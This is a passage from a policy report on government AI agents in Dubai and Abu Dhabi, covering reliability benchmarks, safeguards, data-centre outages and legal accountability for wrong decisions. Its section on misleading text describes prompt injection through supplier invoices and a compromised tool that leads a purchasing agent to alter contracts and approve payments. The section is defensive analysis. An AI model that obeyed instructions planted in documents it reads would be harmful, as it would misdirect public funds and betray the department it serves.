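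Lootah told the magazine that AI resolves more than 95% of service requests autonomously and saves users and businesses 54 million hours a year. The first figure is hard to judge without knowing what counts as a request. It would be unremarkable if questions about opening hours count, but would put Abu Dhabi ahead of almost any government in the world if a request means a licence application handled from start to finish. The hours saved are the public's, so they aren't comparable with the 812,000 staff hours in Dubai's target. The claimed saving averages about 13 hours a year for each of Abu Dhabi's roughly four million residents, including children. That seems high, although businesses that deal with the government every week could account for much of it.

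Stanciuc calls TAMM a model that no democracy can copy. This is probably too strong a claim about the app itself, since Ukraine also put a large share of its public services into one app. It is more convincing about acting before people ask for anything, because a parliament or court might well stop a government from combining the records this requires.

The National (2025) reported that Abu Dhabi was allocating about Dh13 billion between 2025 and 2027 to innovation and the adoption of AI across its departments. Dubai has published no budget for its agents. *TAMM & AI in Government*, an interview with Lootah (Yovchev, 2026), credits Abu Dhabi with training 95% of its workforce for AI.

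Abu Dhabi also has a counterpart to Dubai's 93 agents. In February 2026, its Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, part of the technology group G42, to put AI into back-office work through a set of products called (In)Government. The first phase covers purchasing and personnel, two of Dubai's three fields. The two emirates could learn a lot by measuring the same task in the same way, such as the time from a supplier's invoice to its payment. They may be reluctant to do so, because Abu Dhabi has said it wants to become the world's first AI-native government by 2027, and Dubai's officials use the same phrase for their own plans.

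### Government rules that software can read

Government rules are written for people, often in long documents that refer to one another, and a model that rereads them for each application may interpret them differently each time. All of these agents have this problem, and Abu Dhabi's newest project deals with it.

On 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed an agreement with OpenAI for its Machine-Readable Government initiative. According to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026), the initiative turns a set of policies and regulations into a form AI systems can use to help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decisions. The first pilot, with Abu Dhabi's agriculture and food safety authority, is already running on food imports. The models run on computers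 inside the UAE.

Abu Dhabi hasn't published a worked example, but suppose a rule required frozen chicken to arrive with a health certificate and at least six months of shelf life.

1. Officials split the rule into conditions that software can test, and label each with its clause number. One condition might be that the expiry date falls at least six months after arrival.
2. An importer applies, and the model reads the papers to find the product, the dates and the certificate.
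3. Ordinary code compares the dates.
4. The system reports that the certificate is present but the chicken has only five months left, and points to the clause on shelf life.
5. An official checks the result and decides whether to refuse the shipment.

The clause number is the useful part because an official can look it up in seconds and an importer who disagrees knows exactly what to dispute. But the system could cite the right clause and still have misread the expiry date, perhaps by swapping the day and the month. A careful official would need to see the date on the original document next to the clause.

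Some rules are also hard to put into machine-readable form. Software can check a condition like "six months", but someone has to decide what "suitable packaging" means. The official who writes the machine-readable version might define it with a list of approved materials, which would then act as a new rule that no lawmaker had passed. Abu Dhabi could avoid this by having a person judge every such condition.

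News reports differ slightly on how much the software decides. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes AI that will "return decisions linked to exact clauses", whereas in Stanciuc's account officials make the decisions. The difference affects how much time the software could save. According to the headline of Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), processing times will fall from days to minutes. If an official must approve each case, the software's check may take minutes, but the importer will still have to wait for the official. The whole process would take minutes only if officials responded very promptly or barely looked at what they approved.

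The City AI Agent would also benefit from machine-readable government rules, since the order of its steps depends on the rules of separate departments. Dubai's announcement didn't include a plan to convert those rules.

### Ukraine, Albania and Britain

The best foreign comparison for the City AI Agent is Diia.AI, an assistant on Ukraine's national services portal, Diia. Ukraine's digital ministry opened it as a public test in September 2025. The first service it could complete was issuing an income certificate. A logged-in user asked for one in the chat, and the agent ordered it from the state's records and delivered it to the user's account.

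That was a clever choice for a first service. The service tests two of the hardest parts of any public agent, confirming the user's identity and connecting to a real government database, but it only copies information the state already holds. If the certificate is wrong, the user can order another, and no one has lost a licence or paid a fee. Dubai could start the City AI Agent the same way, with a document that requires records from two departments.

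Albania's Diella, which is better known, began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's services portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a "minister" and gave it responsibility for public procurement, promising tenders free of corruption. According to official figures at the time, Diella had helped issue 36,600 digital documents and provided nearly 1,000 services.

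The portal's numbers showed that people used Diella to get documents. They didn't measure whether it could judge a bid for a road contract, and its title doesn't make it more capable. A government that wants less corrupt tenders has to publish which decisions the software makes, which ones people make, and how often losing bidders win their complaints.

Britain has been slower and more open about its results. In January 2024 its Government Digital Service published findings from a pilot of GOV.UK Chat, which answered questions using pages from the government's website. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the agency concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for a site where people expect the facts to be right, and reported that a few answers contained made-up information.

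GOV.UK Chat was a document-search system that couldn't apply for anything, and its models were far weaker than those of late 2026. The gap between its usefulness and its accuracy still matters, because a survey of satisfied users would not have revealed the errors. People ask a government chatbot questions because they don't know the answers, so they often can't tell when it is wrong.

In January 2026 the British government chose the AI company Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant that does more than answer questions, starting with jobseekers. The assistant might find training for them and explain what support is available. Its intended scope is narrower than Mira's. The government planned to test it in stages before deciding whether to expand it, so it could stop if the pilot went badly.

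### How the systems compare

The table shows the latest stage each government has described. It gives dates for the foreign systems because they may have changed since. "Human approval" means that a person agrees to the software's work before it takes effect.

| System | Stage | Tasks carried out | Human approval | Published evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City AI Agent (Dubai) | Approved November 2026 | None yet; planned procedures across departments | Not specified | None; no savings figure either |
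| The 93 agents (Dubai) | Launched November 2026 | Personnel, finance and purchasing; individual tasks not named | Not specified | None; savings are targets |
| First four federal agents (UAE) | Launched May 2026 | Help for staff in purchasing, tax audit, customer service and IT | Implied, since most of them assist staff | No results announced at launch |
| Mira (UAE) | Due from March 2027 | None yet; residency, identity, passports, education and health first | Includes a step to confirm requests | None; not yet in use |
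| TAMM and AutoGov (Abu Dhabi) | In use | Renewals, bookings and payments | Officials report over 95% of requests resolved autonomously | Officials' own figures, without a method |
| Machine-Readable Government (Abu Dhabi) | Pilot running in November 2026 | Checks on food-import applications | Officials make final decisions | No results announced at signing |
| Diia.AI (Ukraine) | Public test from September 2025 | Income certificates at first | The user requests each certificate | Unclear |
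| Diella (Albania) | On the services portal from January 2025; procurement role from September 2025 | Documents and services on the portal | Unclear for procurement | Usage counts for the portal only |
| GOV.UK assistant (Britain) | Pilot project announced January 2026 | Planned help for jobseekers | To be tested in stages | Yes, for the earlier chatbot |

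## How the agents can fail or be misused

Even a small error rate would produce many errors at the scale Dubai is planning. If the 93 agents carry out 34 million tasks a year and get one in a thousand wrong, they will make 34,000 errors a year, or about 93 a day. Most would be trivial, but a few could leave someone without a salary or send public money to a fraudster.

### How errors multiply

Errors also build up within a single request. The ten-step leave request had almost a 10% chance of a mistake when each step was 99% reliable. That chance rises to about 18% if each step is 98% reliable and falls to about 1% at 99.9%.

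| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

This multiplication assumes that every step is equally reliable, that one wrong step spoils the request, that nobody corrects mistakes along the way, and that mistakes are independent of each other. The last assumption is the weakest. A blurred scan can cause mistakes at several steps, so mistakes tend to cluster in a few requests. The share of requests finished correctly could range from 80%, if no two mistakes fell on the same request, to 98%, if they all fell on the same 2% of requests. The 82% is therefore close to the worst case.

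Clustering also has a drawback. If someone enters the wrong leave rule for a department, an agent can apply it to every employee there before anyone notices.

Checking the agent's work between steps can greatly reduce errors. If a check after each step catches nine in ten mistakes and the agent corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and about 98% of ten-step requests finish correctly. A single check at the end that catches nine in ten faulty requests would do about as well by this calculation, but the agent may already have acted on a mistake by then, for example by paying an invoice.

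The checker also needs to make different mistakes from the agent. A second copy of the same model may misread the same digit in the same blurred scan. If the checker catches only half the agent's mistakes, about 90% of requests finish correctly. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct tasks would also produce about 1.7 million false alarms a year, and officers would soon stop reading them.

### What tests of agents have found

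ERP-Bench, introduced in *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026), is the public test closest to the work of the 93 agents. It tested agents on 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, an office system of the same general kind as GRP. In a typical task, the agent had to fill customers' orders on time and at the lowest cost, using stock, suppliers or a factory. Some of the rules were only in notes attached to records, as they often are in real offices. One program worked out the best possible result in advance, and another checked the records after the agent finished.

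The agents obeyed every rule in 25.9% of 15,000 attempts and found the best plan in 17.4%. When they obeyed the rules, their plans were usually close to the best one. Their main weakness was breaking rules, which is the easier kind to guard against because ordinary code can block an order that breaks a fixed rule.

The results depended heavily on how hard the task was and how the agent used the software. The table gives the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in five attempts.

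| How the agent used Odoo | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct connections, using code | 70.5% | 22.3% |
| A web browser | 46.5% | 7.7% |
| Clicks on an image of the screen | 56.0% | 9.5% |

GRP has direct connections, so Dubai's agents can use the most reliable of these methods, which was also the cheapest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.28 per task with code and $17.65 with a browser.

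Dubai's agents should do much better than these averages, which include weak models. Stronger models have come out since the test in May 2026, and the test's tasks were far larger than Dubai's. Rana and Ivanov allowed up to an hour for each attempt, whereas the average task in Dubai's plan saves 86 seconds. But they acknowledge that their instructions were clearer than many real requests. The test suggests leaving purchases with many interacting rules until last, though it can't predict Dubai's error rate.

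An agent that can do a task may still not do it every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two tests simulated an airline's customer service desk, where agents changed bookings and issued refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, and also tried it with reworded instructions and with tools that sometimes failed.

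The study's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all the models. Over two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved only slightly, though it showed moderate gains on the customer service test.

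Most models handled broken tools well, but many still responded differently when a request was reworded. In Dubai, two employees who describe the same family emergency in different words could therefore get different kinds of leave. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare.

The customer service test resembles the City AI Agent more than it does the 93 agents, since residents will describe their needs in their own words and some requests will involve fees. But 26 airline tasks are a small sample, and the researchers relied on an AI model to judge the violations. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly distinguish an assistant whose work a person reviews from an agent whose output takes effect immediately. A 90% success rate may be good enough for the assistant but unacceptable for the agent.

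Average scores can also hide the worst cases. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and evaluators should examine everything an agent does during a task as well as the final result. For example, an agent might pay the right invoice after first opening 50 salary records it had no reason to see.

### Failures in personnel, finance and purchasing

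If a personnel agent underpays employees, they usually notice within days, but they are less likely to notice or report an overpayment. Suppose an agent misapplies a new housing allowance and overpays 300 people by Dh500 a month. After six months, the government would have to recover Dh900,000, much of it already spent. Ordinary code could catch this early by comparing each month's payroll with the last and flagging any rise not explained by a new hire or pay decision.

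Mistakes about employee leave involve less money but can be impossible to undo. If an agent wrongly refuses an employee leave for the day of their father's operation, correcting the decision the following week doesn't help them.

In finance, an agent might pay the same invoice twice. A supplier may send one copy by email and another through a website, and a poor scan can turn a zero in the invoice number into the letter O. A program that looks only for identical numbers would treat the copies as two invoices. An agent could catch the duplicate by comparing the dates, goods and amounts, but it could also miss it.

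Technical faults can also cause duplicate payments. If the connection drops just after a payment, the agent may receive no confirmation and pay again. The finance program can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and rejecting any second payment with the same reference.

False invoices are easier to stop for goods than for services. The department can compare an invoice for chairs with its delivery record, but 40 hours of consulting leave no goods to count. An agent can check that the contract exists and the hourly rate is right. Someone who worked with the consultant still has to confirm the hours.

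In purchasing, an agent can steer a tender towards one supplier without anyone intending it, for example by copying an unneeded warranty term from an old order. An official could also do this deliberately by asking the agent for requirements that only one company meets, and the draft would look neutral because a machine wrote it.

This kind of bias is hard to see in a single tender, so auditors should compare many. If three similar suppliers compete for 60 contracts, each should win about 20. A supplier that wins 35 may be better, but auditors would have good reason to read the specifications for those contracts.

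### Text that misleads an agent

An agent's instructions and the documents it reads both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. Wording that a clerk would ignore in an invoice, bid or email can therefore change what the agent does. A deliberate attempt to make this happen is called prompt injection. It matters most for the agents in finance and purchasing, which would read documents from outside companies.

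Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain cover this risk in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend filtering what agents read and ranking the sources of instructions, so that a supplier's letter can't override the department's rules. But they expect these measures to solve only part of the problem. It is safer to assume that someone will eventually mislead an agent, so the department should limit what that agent could then do.

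The agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. The weakness would be worse in a group of 93 agents if each accepted the others' work without checking it. One agent could add a false supplier to the list of suppliers, and another could pay it because it was listed.

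Employees could misuse an agent's access. A clerk who isn't allowed to see a colleague's salary might ask an agent that can see it. The agent should have only the access rights of the person making the request, and GRP should check those rights each time.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot is a well-documented case of a government AI system giving the public bad advice. Mayor Eric Adams's administration released it in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of MyCity, a larger project to bring the city's services together online.

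Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in early 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. It also could not correctly state the minimum wage, and it suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who use federal housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash despite a 2020 city law.

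Adams left the chatbot online and promised to fix it. According to THE CITY (2024), it was still encouraging illegal behaviour a week after the first report. By then, the city had labelled it a "beta product" and told users to check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. Offenhartz (2024) covered the story for a national audience in *New York City's AI chatbot*, published by the Associated Press. The city later improved some answers and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would accept.

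The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city took it down by 4 February and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed the whole MyCity project poorly and had spent $100 million on it. The chatbot accounted for only a small part of that sum.

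Newer models would probably answer these questions much better, so the city's response is more relevant to Dubai than the chatbot's technology. After journalists found the errors, officials relied largely on warning users to check the answers. As with Britain's chatbot, people who didn't know the rules could hardly do that. A warning would be even less useful with the City AI Agent, because it could submit an application before the resident checked its work.

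Before opening the City AI Agent to the public, Dubai could ask people outside the development team to test it with questions whose answers they already know. The city should also decide in advance which errors would lead it to switch off a service.

### Safeguards

Most of the controls that government offices already use to limit mistakes and fraud by staff also work for agents. The first is limited access. An agent that reads invoices needs to see orders and deliveries, but it doesn't need to see medical leave or change a supplier's bank account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. They also recommend that systems check permission at each sensitive action, since a permission granted at launch may be out of date a year later.

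Offices also separate ordering from paying, so that nobody can invent a purchase and then pay for it. The agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, but two agents are less independent than two people. If both agents use the same model and read the same misleading document, both may accept it. The paying agent should rely on GRP's order and delivery records and ignore the ordering agent's explanation. A person should approve large payments.

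Officials have to set the spending limit above which an agent needs approval, since an agent shouldn't decide when its own work needs approval. A limit on each payment isn't enough. If agents could pay invoices below Dh5,000 without approval, one could pay ten invoices of Dh4,900 from the same supplier, for a total of Dh49,000. A second limit on each supplier's monthly total would prevent most of this.

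Logs let investigators reconstruct what happened. A useful log records who made the request, what the agent read, which records it changed and who approved the result. The agent must not be able to edit the log. At 34 million tasks a year, the logs would cover about 93,000 tasks a day, far more than anyone could read, so Digital Dubai would need software to pick out unusual cases.

Sampling finished work shows how often the agents are wrong. To be 95% confident that an agent makes fewer than one error in a thousand, a reviewer has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no errors. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. Checking all 93 agents this way would take 9,300 hours, about 1% of the hours the agents are supposed to save.

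But a sample of that size catches very few of the mistakes. If the agents made 34,000 errors a year, checking 279,000 tasks would find fewer than 300 of them. Officials should use sampling to decide which agents to restrict or repair, and payments and salary changes still need their own checks. Reviewers should also examine a larger share of risky tasks than of routine lookups, because a random sample would consist mostly of lookups.

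The agencies also advise organisations to introduce agents gradually and to plan how to undo their actions. An agent could begin by drafting invoice decisions while clerks make the real ones, so that the department could compare the two before letting the agent pay anything. The department could then let it pay small invoices, and withdraw that permission if its error rate rose.

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of the work in Dubai's three fields, since salary records are sensitive and payments can be hard to recover. Agents could still sort documents, look for missing information and prepare drafts. The UAE did not help write the guidance and has no obligation to follow it. The agencies are probably too cautious about small payments with a firm limit, but their advice is a good reason not to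 let agents make final decisions on pay and tenders for now.

Dubai already has an information security regulation, an AI security policy and yearly audits of GRP, but the launch reports don't explain how these apply to the 93 agents. A yearly audit would also be too slow to catch an error that an agent repeats every day.

### Dependence on data centres

Even a well-designed agent stops working if its data centre fails. In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and another strike damaged a facility in Bahrain. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Businesses, banks and government entities used the affected services. Several large UAE banks had outages at the same time, although the newspaper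 could not establish whether the strikes caused them.

Cloud companies normally protect customers by dividing a region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another. This works well for a fire or a power cut in one building. But the strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, so plans that relied on moving work between zones failed (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). The National (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain later in March, and damage to another zone there in April took the whole region offline.

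On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach.

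Government bodies may not have that option. Christian points out that data residency rules require some of them, along with banks and hospitals, to keep their data inside the country, so they could not legally move it abroad and had to wait for local systems to recover. A government can reduce this risk by storing copies with different companies and at more distant sites within the country, but a war could affect all of them. Allowing encrypted backups abroad would protect the data better but give the government less control over it. The UAE has also considered underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

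The launch reports don't name the suppliers of the 93 agents, so it is unclear whether a similar attack would stop them. The agents could fail even if GRP kept running, because the AI models may be in a different data centre from the records. At the planned rate, a two-week outage would leave 1.3 million tasks undone, which would take staff about 31,000 hours to clear if each took 86 seconds.

Departments would find that much easier if they still had people who knew how to do the work. An entity that cuts its finance team after adopting the agents should keep enough trained staff to pay salaries and urgent invoices by hand, and have them practise doing so. The City AI Agent needs a similar fallback, with a way to resume unfinished cases without charging residents twice.

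## Who is responsible when an agent gets a decision wrong

If an agent in Dubai wrongly refuses a permit or a payment, the government entity using the agent is almost certainly legally responsible. But the person affected may struggle to find out why they were refused or to get an official to review the case. UAE law gives people a right to human review of automated decisions, though government entities are exempt.

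### A resident refused a building permit

Building permits are a good test case because Dubai Municipality is already developing an agent to decide applications. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai redefines the future of building permits with an AI system* describes software that will read villa drawings, check them against the Dubai Building Code and issue permits "without human intervention". Staff will review only "exceptional cases", a term the announcement doesn't define. The municipality announced the project in August 2026 with a 26-week schedule, so full rollout could come around February 2027.

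*Dubai villa building permits for Emiratis now take five working days* (Khalil, 2026) reports that the approval rate under a self-licensing scheme for Emiratis' villas recently rose to 81.59%. Almost one in five applications were therefore not approved, although some may only have needed corrected drawings.

Suppose the agent refuses a permit because it reads a staircase as 1.1 metres wide and the code requires 1.2. The stairs really are 1.2 metres wide, but the agent has measured between the handrails. (The measurements are hypothetical.)

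The refusal legally counts as the municipality's decision under the UAE's *Federal Decree Law of 2021 on Electronic Transactions and Trust Services*. Article 12 attributes a message from an automated system to whoever had the system programmed, so the municipality can't tell the owner to complain to the software company instead. Article 28 also lets government authorities issue permits and decisions as electronic records with full legal effect.

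Article 11 makes a contract valid even if no person took part in making it, but the decree-law has no matching article for permits and refusals. Article 28 allows an electronic record instead of a paper one, which isn't the same as allowing a decision that no official has considered. An Australian court considered this issue in 2018, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. A computer-generated letter had seemed to let a taxpayer off some interest. The majority held that the letter wasn't a decision, because no official had made up their mind, and the taxpayer lost. In Dubai, the same argument might help an owner challenge an automatic refusal, but it might also undermine an automatic permit for a villa that is already half-built.

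The rules on giving reasons are weaker. Dubai's own *Law No. (9) of 2022 Regulating the Provision of Digital Services* (Supreme Legislation Committee in the Emirate of Dubai, 2022) requires entities, under Article 6, to explain their procedures and requirements clearly, keep records, maintain audit processes and let customers comment on the service. It doesn't require them to explain an individual refusal. The law doesn't mention AI agents or human review, creates no appeal against a refused service and has no article on penalties. Digital Dubai can also exempt an entity from any of the Article 6 rules, temporarily or permanently.

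The municipality promises "immediate, clear feedback" when a design needs changes. This could be better than the feedback many applicants get from a human reviewer. If the notice gave the clause and the 1.1-metre figure, the owner's engineer would quickly find the mistake. But the promise was made in a press release, so the owner can't enforce it, and the feedback may go only to the engineering consultancy that submitted the drawings.

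Resubmitting the same drawings probably won't help, since the agent may measure between the handrails again. The owner needs a person to look at them. The digital services law guarantees a channel for comments and suggestions but sets no deadline for a reply. The owner can also go to court over the permit, which was supposed to take minutes, but a 1996 Dubai law on lawsuits against the government requires claimants to send their claim to the government's legal department first and allow two months for a settlement.

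The error may also be in another department's records. Dubai's 2015 law on data sharing, Law No. 26, governs how entities classify and exchange data, and the digital services law requires them to have procedures to keep their data accurate. Neither law gives residents a single office to go to. If the municipality refuses a permit because the property register has the wrong plot size, the owner may have to get the register corrected before asking the municipality to decide again.

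### Where the right to human review applies

Article 18 of the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) would help the villa owner because it lets people object to automated decisions, especially those that have legal consequences or harm them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract or another law provides for, or that the person agreed to beforehand. If the person asks, the organisation must include "the human element" in a review. Article 13 lets people ask, free of charge, which decisions about them came from automated processing.

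But Article 2 excludes both government data and "governmental entities which control or process Personal Data". A bank that automatically refuses a loan is closer to having to offer a human review than a municipality that automatically refuses a permit. (Banking data with its own legislation is excluded too, so an online shop may be the safer example.)

It is unclear whether state-owned companies have duties under the decree-law. Its definition of an "establishment" includes companies that the federal or local government owns wholly or in part. Dubai's electricity and water authority is a listed company with the government as its main shareholder, so it could be a company with duties under the law or a governmental entity without them. In the earlier example of a family moving home, the family might have a right to human review when an agent closes its electricity account but not when an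 agent rejects its tenancy. Even for companies, the deadline to comply is six months after the government issues detailed regulations.

The decree-law also doesn't cover free zones that have their own data laws. Dubai has a local model in one of them, the Dubai International Financial Centre, which gives people a right to object to solely automated decisions and have a person review them. The centre has also had a regulation on autonomous systems since 2023.

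### A supplier refused payment

In the earlier example of the office chair supplier, all 40 chairs might arrive but the storekeeper might enter only 38. The agent would compare the records, find two chairs missing and hold the invoice. If the supplier is a company, it can't use the data decree-law, because that law protects only natural persons.

In most other ways the supplier is better off than the villa owner, because it has a contract. The department owes Dh12,000 for 40 chairs whatever its agent concluded, so the supplier doesn't need to know how the agent reasoned. A signed delivery note is good evidence, and if the case went to court, the department would have to justify not paying. The general rules on contracts are now in a new federal Civil Transactions Law, which Chambers' *E-commerce and digital contracts in the UAE* dates to 1 June 2026.

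The electronic transactions decree-law also favours suppliers when a department's agent makes a mistake. If the agent sends the same purchase order twice, Article 12 lets the supplier treat the copies as two orders, unless it knew or should have known that one was a duplicate. A department that wanted 40 chairs could owe for 80. The law makes an exception for errors that the supplier should have recognised as the result of a technical failure during transmission, but a model misreading a quantity is not a transmission failure. Departments therefore have a financial reason to check what their agents send.

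Dubai's main law on government purchasing is *Law No. (12) of 2020 Concerning Contracts and Warehouse Management* (Supreme Legislation Committee in the Emirate of Dubai, 2020). The law's aims include integrity, transparency and equal opportunities for suppliers, according to Dubai Media Office. The law also aims to give the automation of purchasing a legal framework, according to Gulf News' *Department of Finance will come up framework to regulate all such processes*. In 2020, automation probably meant online tenders and stock records. Software that drafts a specification and decides which companies to invite raises a different problem, because the companies it leaves out don't know there is a decision to contest.

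If the department pays for 38 chairs and withholds Dh600, suing would cost the supplier far more than it could recover. A small company that wants the next contract may not even complain. A department could therefore underpay dozens of suppliers and receive almost no complaints.

### Employees and the officials who approve

If an AI agent mishandles a government employee's leave request, the employee can use the same grievance procedure as if a manager had refused it. Dubai's 2018 law on government human resources provides for grievances within each entity and appeals to a central committee. The law covers human staff and has no category for software that does clerical work.

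An agent can't face a disciplinary hearing, so the official who approved its work is the easiest person to blame. A finance officer who had to approve 300 invoices in an eight-hour day would have 96 seconds for each, which is too little time to call the storekeeper. If an invoice turned out to be false, the record would show that the officer approved it. It would be unfair to punish the officer without asking who set the workload. A sensible internal rule would also hold managers responsible for the approval workloads they set.

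### When the agent acts for a resident

The City AI Agent poses a harder problem because it would file applications in a resident's name. The electronic transactions decree-law defines the originator of a document as the person who sends it or the person on whose behalf it is sent. If the City AI Agent files a tenancy application with the wrong start date, the tenant could therefore be the originator, even though the mistake came from the government's software.

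Dubai's digital services law could make this worse. Article 8 treats what customers do through a digital channel as if they had done it in person. Under Article 7, customers who fail to meet their obligations, such as keeping their data up to date, are solely liable for the resulting damage. That rule is presumably meant for people who type in an old address, but an official could use it to hold a tenant liable when the agent misreads a lease.

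A court might well refuse to hold a resident liable for the government's mistake, but a tenant shouldn't have to go to court. Before launch, officials could promise that the government will pay for the agent's errors unless the resident gave the agent false information. They would need to keep the resident's original request with the application the agent filed, so anyone could see where the wrong date came from.

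Private companies may also run part of the system. Article 10 of the digital services law lets entities outsource a service with official approval, under an agreement that sets out each side's rights and duties. A department that has to compensate a resident could try to recover the money from its contractor. The resident isn't a party to that agreement and will probably never see it.

### Dubai's AI policy and the rules on agents

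Dubai's AI Policy for Government Entities, which officials announced in April 2025, is the closest thing to a rulebook for agents. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025) describes a single framework for all departments, based on explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. Explainability is the most useful of these to the villa owner, since any sensible version of it would require a notice to say "staircase 1.1 metres, minimum 1.2" rather than just "does not comply". But the announcement sets no penalty for ignoring the policy, names no enforcer and gives residents no way to invoke it.

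The policy probably still binds departments in practice. Sheikh Hamdan witnessed its launch and chairs the Executive Council, so a director general would be unwise to ignore it openly. Dubai Media Office says the AI+ training programme includes a course for chief AI officers on implementing the policy. But this pressure from above can improve how departments behave without helping a resident in a dispute with one of them.

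Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* offers guidance on making AI fair, accountable, transparent and explainable. It includes a tool developers can use to assess themselves, though they have an obvious reason to be lenient. At least one entity, the emirate's culture authority Dubai Culture, has turned such principles into its own policy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Management System Policy* (2024) commits it to ISO 42001, an international standard that covers how organisations manage their AI systems but doesn't give anyone a right to appeal.

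Funding may turn out to be the strongest means of enforcement. In October 2025 the Department of Finance called on government entities to hire AI suppliers that hold the Dubai AI Seal, the government's accreditation. One official quoted in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance calls on government entities to contract AI certified suppliers* spoke of "requiring" the seal, a stronger term than the headline's "calls on". Refusing to fund contracts with other suppliers would enforce that requirement. But the seal certifies the company, and a certified company's agent can still make errors, such as misreading a staircase.

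The documents of 2026 add little for someone with a complaint. Dubai Media Office reports that Digital Dubai's white paper on the AI Integration Matrix stresses data quality and compliance with ethical and regulatory frameworks, but the matrix is a method for planning projects and sets out no duties. At federal level, the UAE government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* aims for ethical use and privacy protection. Omar Al Olama, the federal minister for AI, went further in October with an "agents control tower" to follow the decisions of AI systems, according to Khalil of Sky News Arabia. This sounds like monitoring by officials, which could catch errors early, but it isn't clear whether it would cover Dubai's agents or whether residents could request anything through it.

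Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) warned in June that governance in the UAE had to move from policy documents to operational controls. That is a fair criticism of Dubai's published rules, because a department could follow all of them in good faith and still have no procedure for the owner with the staircase.

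### The European rule

The European Union has a much firmer rule in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in.

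Unlike the UAE's data decree-law, this one covers public bodies.

| | Dubai government entity | Private company under the UAE data decree-law | Public body in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated decisions | No general limit in the digital services law | Allowed, but people may object, with exceptions | Restricted if they have serious effects, with exceptions |
| Review by a person | No express right in the digital services law | On request | A right under contract or consent; otherwise depends on the authorising law |
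| Explanation | Feedback promised for villa permits | Information on request about automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved |

A European city could still build Dubai's permit agent, but it would need a law allowing it. Germany's administrative procedure act goes further and permits fully automated decisions only where officials have no discretion, so an agent could decide by itself whether a staircase is wide enough, but not whether a villa suits its surroundings.

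The weak point of the European rule is the word "solely", because a department could avoid the rule by having an official approve each refusal without reading it. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If Dubai copied the rule, it would have the same problem, since its departments could count a review as short as the finance officer's 96 seconds as "human review". The rule would not help the chair company either, because European data law also protects only people.

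### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two scandals in countries with strong courts show how much damage automated decisions can do when people can't easily contest them.

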